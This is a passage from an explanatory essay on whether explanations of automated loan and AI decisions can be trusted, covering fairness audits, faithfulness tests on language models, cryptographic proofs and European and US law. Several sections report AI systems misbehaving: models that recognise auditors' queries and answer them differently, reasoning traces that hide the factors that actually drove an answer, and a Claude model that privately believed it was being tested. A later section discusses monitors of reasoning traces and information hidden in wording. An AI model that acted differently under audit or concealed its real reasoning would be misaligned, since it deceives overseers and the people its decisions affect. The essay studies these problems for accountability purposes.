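| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The paper's own numbers are higher, from 160 to 2,555. They correspond to 99.9% confidence rather than the stated 99%, and the figures for age and employment are swapped.

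Le Merrer and Trédan take these results as evidence that the lie is hard to detect. It is hard for an applicant, but an auditor with a direct connection to the model could run 327 pairs in seconds, unless the company limits her queries or blocks her. Strong discrimination takes far fewer pairs to detect. Suppose a model approves 60% of applications when the applicant is young and 40% of the same applications when the applicant is old, and being young never counts against anyone. Changing the age then reverses 20% of the decisions, and 21 pairs are enough. One pair is enough for the Northside model, which refuses everyone from one district and nobody else.

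The company may recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently, as the models built by Slack and colleagues did with LIME and SHAP. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) addresses a similar problem by checking the company's answers against another source of information about its model, even an imperfect one. In the paper's tests on census data, the company altered its answers until the disadvantaged group's success rate was at least 80% of the other group's. The method detected the manipulation 57% of the time when the company shifted scores, 70% when it used positive discrimination, and 80% when it changed answers at random.

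#### Changing one concept in a prompt

Auditors who can query a language model freely can also test its self-explanations without planting hints. Matton and colleagues automated the kind of swap they had used on the nursing candidates. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and writes new versions that each remove or change one concept. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and compare how much each concept affects the answer with how often the explanations cite it.

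To measure the effect, they multiply each answer's new share by the logarithm of its new share divided by its old one, and add up the results. Swapping the nursing candidates' genders raised the older candidate's share from 26% to 70%, so the effect is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

A concept that makes no difference to the answer has an effect of 0. Gender has an effect of 0.42 but a mention rate of 0%, because none of the explanations mentioned it. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates across all the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mention the influential concepts most often, and negative if they mention the least influential ones most often.

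In one question, a low-income man helping with a bake sale asks for help with the measurements while a rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

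The correlation across these three rows is −0.5. The published score is −0.34 because the researchers also use the other questions to stabilize their estimates.

GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and cited the ambiguity of the question. That answer was sensible, but the stated reason was at best incomplete. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, the model frequently chose the one who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. They suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people by social group.

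| Average faithfulness | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score rests on only 30 questions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the ranking means little. The averages also don't show what kind of reason is missing. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social-bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's. In a medical case about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which affected its answer most, but always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

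The method can miss an influence when two concepts carry the same information. If a prompt states a person's gender and says she attended a women's college, removing one of these facts may not change the answer because the model can still use the other. The model that writes the new versions also makes mistakes. Even so, this is the most direct of these tests for checking whether a particular fact influenced an answer.

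### Proof without seeing the model

Companies often refuse to let outsiders examine their models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a bank could keep its model secret and still prove that it computed an explanation correctly.

Before taking applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's internal weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later switch to another model that matches it. With each decision, the bank sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

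A bank could rerun LIME, which tests altered copies of a customer's application, until it gets a convenient reason. To prevent this, the customer sends a random number, which the software combines with one the bank committed to earlier. The result determines the altered copies, so neither side can choose them.

A valid proof guarantees that the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, so it could not invent a new rule for each applicant. It also guarantees that the bank ran LIME with the promised settings. In tests on small neural networks, making a proof took up to about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. That is fast enough for a loan decision, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units, far smaller than any language model.

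The proof does not make LIME faithful. Suppose a bank commits to one of the models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME. The bank can run LIME as promised and the proof will be valid, but the explanation will still hide the biased rule. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from corrupting the model, and that faithfulness is a separate requirement. A customer who sees a valid proof may easily assume that the explanation is also faithful.

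### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers can look at a language model's internal activity while it produces an answer. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't understand just by reading them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates activations, the numbers a language model computes internally, into text. One language model describes the numbers in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other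 methods.

The descriptions are explanations too, so they can be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, although the descriptions became more informative during training. A description also shows at most what information is present in the activations, not whether the model used it. For instance, the tool can detect a user's gender from the activations, but an auditor still has to change the gender and compare the answers to find out whether it affected them.

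Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and less into its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

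One reason Lindsey gives is that reasoning traces may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

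### What an ordinary user can do

| Check | What it can establish | Could an ordinary user do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one letter | The reason is true of the applicant and fits the decision | Yes |
| Comparing letters | The stated reason can't account for both decisions | Only with a nearly identical applicant |
| Comparing a surrogate's fidelity between groups | The surrogate is less accurate for one group | No, it takes many decisions and everyone's group |
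| Changing one feature or concept | That feature affects the answer | Yes with a chatbot, rarely with a bank |
| Checking a cryptographic proof | The company computed the explanation as promised | Yes, if the company provides one |
| Reading internal activity | Certain information is probably present in the model | No, it takes access to the model's internals |

A chatbot user can detect a large effect with modest effort. In the nursing example, 20 answers to each version would usually be enough to distinguish 26% from 70%. Distinguishing 45% from 50% would take well over 1,000 answers to each version, so it is realistic only with software.

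A loan applicant can't safely test the bank's explanation by reapplying with even one detail changed, because giving a false age, for example, could be fraud. It would be more useful to give the bank's letter to a regulator or consumer group, which may already have one from a similar applicant whom the bank accepted.

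## Whether a duty to explain protects people

A regulator can punish a bank for a false refusal letter only if the law requires the letter to be true. European and American law both entitle refused applicants to reasons, but they differ in how clearly they require those reasons to be accurate, who can check them, and the consequences of giving false ones.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by automated means. The leading interpretation of this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy.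 When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that, according to the Austrian court hearing her case, showed very good credit standing.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complex the calculation. The agency might satisfy this duty by telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, but sending her a formula would not be enough.

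The explanation therefore has to describe the system accurately. The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, and its expert wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice did not require this. If the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

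Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

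It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. On that reading, the right already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

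American law is the most explicit about accuracy. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and it isn't enough to tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and a lender using a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason. The Northside letter would break both rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but these requirements don't depend on that kind of guidance.

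| | Must the explanation be true of the model? | Who can check it? | What can a false one cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | Yes, it must describe what the company actually did | Data protection authorities and courts | Compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | Not expressly, though a court could read "meaningful" as it did under the GDPR | National authorities | Penalties set by each country, since the Act's main list of fines omits Article 86 |
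| **US credit law** | Yes | Regulators, and courts if the applicant sues | Compensation, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case |

### The argument that explanations can't settle a dispute

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, argues that post hoc explanations cannot do what such laws want from them. The argument predates the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and the final AI Act, but it doesn't depend on the wording of either. It runs roughly as follows:

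1. The bank writes the explanation, and it wants its refusal to stand.
2. Many different explanations fit the same decision, and nothing in a complicated model marks one of them as the true reason.
3. The applicant can't test the explanation, because that requires access to the model.
4. An examiner who has access can test the model's decisions directly, so she doesn't need the explanation either.

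If all four hold, an explanation won't help anyone contest a decision, and it may persuade people that the decision was objective when it wasn't.

To support the first premise, Bordt and colleagues compare the bank with a human expert. An expert who regularly explains her decisions to the same people will lose their trust if her reasons turn out to be bad. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and never deals with the bank again, so the bank risks less by giving bad reasons.

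The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from small experiments. In the German Credit dataset, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of model. When the researchers generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one kind of model, fewer than half also worked for another kind. On breast cancer data, they found it hard to tell the SHAP charts of a 96% accurate classifier from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

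The official American rules leave lenders a similar choice. The commentary to Regulation B lets a lender find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. These can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| | Applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
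|---|---|---|---|
| Points for income | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Points for credit history | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Largest shortfall | | Credit history (8 points) | Income (12 points) |

If the letter has room for one reason, the lender can truthfully give either.

But the second premise proves less than it seems to. Even if a model has no single true reason for a decision, some statements about it are plainly false, such as the Northside bank's claim that low income decided the case. The law can forbid that claim, but stopping a bank from picking the most convenient of several true explanations is much harder.

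Taylor (2023) raises a related philosophical objection in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. He argues that, given why people want explanations, what they need is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get from an automated system. That may be true of complicated models, but the Northside rule has only two inputs, and its applicants would still get the wrong reason.

### A defence for almost any decision

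An applicant who can't query the model might at least check the reason given for its decision against public records. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) tested how much that would protect her.

They used the COMPAS data, setting aside 1,235 defendants as test cases. Their imaginary company defends each decision by pointing to a group the defendant belongs to. It might say that people with the same number of past convictions are significantly more likely to reoffend than defendants in general. The statement can mention at most three features, cannot mention race, sex or age, and must pass a statistical test on the remaining records. Anyone with those records can check the statement.

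The weakness is that everyone belongs to many groups. A man with several past convictions and a minor current charge may be in one group that reoffends more than average and another that reoffends less. The company can truthfully cite the convictions to justify calling him high-risk, or the charge to justify calling him low-risk. For 850 of the 1,235 defendants (69%), the company could defend either decision.

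Zhou and Joachims then applied this method to four systems. One used the original COMPAS ratings, one sorted defendants only by race, one predicted perfectly who would reoffend, and one decided at random.

| System | Decisions it could defend | Consistency without race | Consistency with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS ratings | 91.6% | 67% | 69% |
| Race only | 88.3% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect foresight | 91.7% | 67% | 68% |
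| Random | 83.5% | 50% | 50% |

The company could defend the purely racist system almost as often as the perfect one. Someone who saw only her own case would have little chance of telling which system the company had used.

The consistency columns assume that auditors can see every case. For each justification, the auditors take all the defendants it would fit and calculate the share who got the same decision. The racist system scored only five points below the perfect one, and Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold that would separate honest simplification from a cover-up. The racism became obvious when the auditors wrote their own justifications and allowed them to mention race. The racist system's consistency then rose from 62% to 92%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

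The auditors needed the decisions but not the company's explanations for that comparison, which supports the fourth premise of Bordt and colleagues. However, a real system that used race as one of many factors would produce a smaller jump, which could be hard to distinguish from the slight rise for COMPAS.

These justifications would not satisfy the Court of Justice, because they state facts about past defendants, whereas the Court requires an account of what the system did. An applicant still couldn't tell such a justification from such an account by checking the facts.

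In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) propose replacing transparency with justification. They argue that people who want to contest a decision are better served by understanding why it is correct than by learning how the algorithm works. A full justification would be valuable because a decision and its opposite can't both be correct. But a company can produce what looks like a full justification for most decisions by giving only the evidence that supports them, so an applicant would need someone independent to look for evidence on the other side.

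### Penalties, access and wrong facts

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the law can change the bank's incentives by penalizing false reasons, but this works only if someone detects them often enough. Suppose one false letter in 1,000 leads to the maximum American punitive award of $10,000. The expected cost is then $10 per false letter, before compensation and legal fees. European fines can be far higher, so a large bank would take a serious risk by sending false letters systematically. Even then, penalties for false reasons would not stop the bank from choosing whichever true reasons suit it.

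CK's case shows how slowly such rights can work, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as she did. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information. The ruling became final, but the company gave her nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had done enough. She had to sue again. The Court of Justice gave its interpretation in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and left the Austrian court to apply it.

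Her case also weakens the third premise a little. She could tell something was wrong because a very good score didn't fit a refusal, but a careful company would have sent her a reason that matched its decision.

Auditor access is a better reply. The GDPR lets supervisory authorities demand all the information they need, so an official can check things an applicant can't. Bordt and colleagues answer that such an official should ignore the explanation and look for discrimination herself. That is good advice for judging the system as a whole, but *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out that evidence about a system's overall performance can't be used to assign blame for a particular decision. An audit might show that a bank refuses too many people from Northside without showing that postcode decided one woman's application.

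Here the letter is useful because it commits the bank to a claim. If the letter gives income as the reason, an official can rerun the application with a higher income, and then with a different postcode. If only the postcode changes the result, she has shown that the bank discriminated and that it misinformed the applicant. So explanations aren't redundant once an examiner has access, contrary to what Bordt and colleagues say. They may protect people mostly because someone might check them.

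An explanation can also reveal a mistake about the applicant, which she can identify without access to the model. If the bank's refusal letter cites a missed payment and she has never missed one, she can prove the bank wrong from her own records. Their interests don't conflict much here, since the bank gains nothing by refusing a reliable borrower over a clerical error. The paper's conclusion is too sweeping, because post hoc explanations can help even when the two sides are otherwise opponents.

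But an explanation can help people find a wrong fact only if it mentions that fact, and in the example from Shanklin and colleagues it didn't. A copy of the data would be a more reliable safeguard. The Court of Justice noted that the GDPR guarantees access to a copy separately from the right to an explanation, so applicants in Europe can check every entry the bank holds about them. They can then use a good explanation to decide which entries to check first.

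### Readable models and outcome tests

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using models that people can read. She argues that they often predict as well as complicated ones on structured data such as criminal records. Her example is a set of three short rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. If a bank has to publish such rules and use them, it can't invent a separate reason for each applicant.

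Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that a readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one, but would rather face that trade-off openly than rely on explanations of opaque models, explanations they call "fool's gold". Bordt and colleagues worry that banning opaque models could hold back innovation. They also knew of no research on readable models in disputes between opposing parties. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but a bank could still publish one model and run another, or choose a readable rule that uses postcode as a stand-in for race. With the readable rule, the applicant could at least see the postcode and object.

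It might be possible to make only the deciding step readable. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials. A logic solver derives each decision from stated criteria and returns the derivation, the assumptions it made, and the conditions that would reverse the result. A doctor can override an assumption and run the solver again. The derivation is faithful to that step because it is how the solver reached its answer, but it can't correct mistakes in the medical facts the solver receives. The approach suits eligibility rules, which people have already written down, but a bank that wants a model to discover patterns in repayment data has no such rules to give the solver.

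Outcome tests examine a model's decisions without changing the model. The examiner chooses the cases herself and might measure how often the model approves equally qualified people from different groups. The bank's stated reasons can't mislead her, though the bank may still try to recognise her test cases.

Popoola and Sheppard object that a model can reach equal outcomes through unequal reasoning. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income. An examiner who looked only at those two approvals would miss this. But if the model weighs debt and income differently for each group, some borderline applicants will probably get different decisions, and an examiner with enough test cases should find them.

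A refused applicant cannot learn the reason for the refusal from an outcome test. Regulators could use such tests to decide whether a bank may keep its model, while applicants keep the right to a reason for their refusal and to a copy of their data. Combining the tests with these rights seems better than choosing between them, provided that an official can check the reasons against the model.

### Reporting how far reasoning traces can be trusted

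A bank that uses a language model may not know whether the model's stated reasons are true. The Court of Justice allows no exception for complexity, so pasting a reasoning trace into a refusal letter would be risky. Davies and Bearman, in a report updated in November 2026, want developers to publish figures that would show how far people can rely on these traces. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates:

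| What developers would report | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Access to raw traces and details of the model's architecture, for qualified outsiders | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for hard problems |
| A readability score from 0 to 4 | Whether a person can follow the trace |
| Results from several faithfulness tests | Whether the trace reflects the actual reasoning |
| The share of harmful behaviour that monitoring misses | Whether monitors catch what matters |
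| Monitoring results with and without the trace | Whether the trace adds anything to watching the model's actions |

They ask for several faithfulness tests because no single one catches every failure. Testers would plant hints, alter the trace, and reword it to look for information hidden in the model's choice of words. If the model performs worse after a rewording that keeps the meaning, it was probably relying on information hidden in the original wording.

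Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report the last indicator fully and the other four partly. The researchers take this as evidence that the whole set is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each indicator. But a partial report may cover only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that full reporting would be easy. Most of the tests are also private, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the figures.

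Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of earlier models and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough.

Two other proposals go further. Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report, with outside verification, the longest computation a model can perform without producing a readable intermediate step, and to publish a policy on designs that might lengthen it. Shah and Dragan want developers to commit to transparent designs, possibly backed by regulation, and to show that any departure from written reasoning doesn't make their models harder to monitor.

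These proposals aim mainly at catching dangerous behaviour by AI systems. An average is useful for that, because a monitor that reads thousands of traces can miss some signs and still work. It is less useful to a loan applicant, who has only one trace. If a developer reported that traces mention the deciding factor 80% of the time, a bank that relied on them could expect to leave that factor out of one letter in five, and neither the bank nor the applicant would know which letters omitted it.
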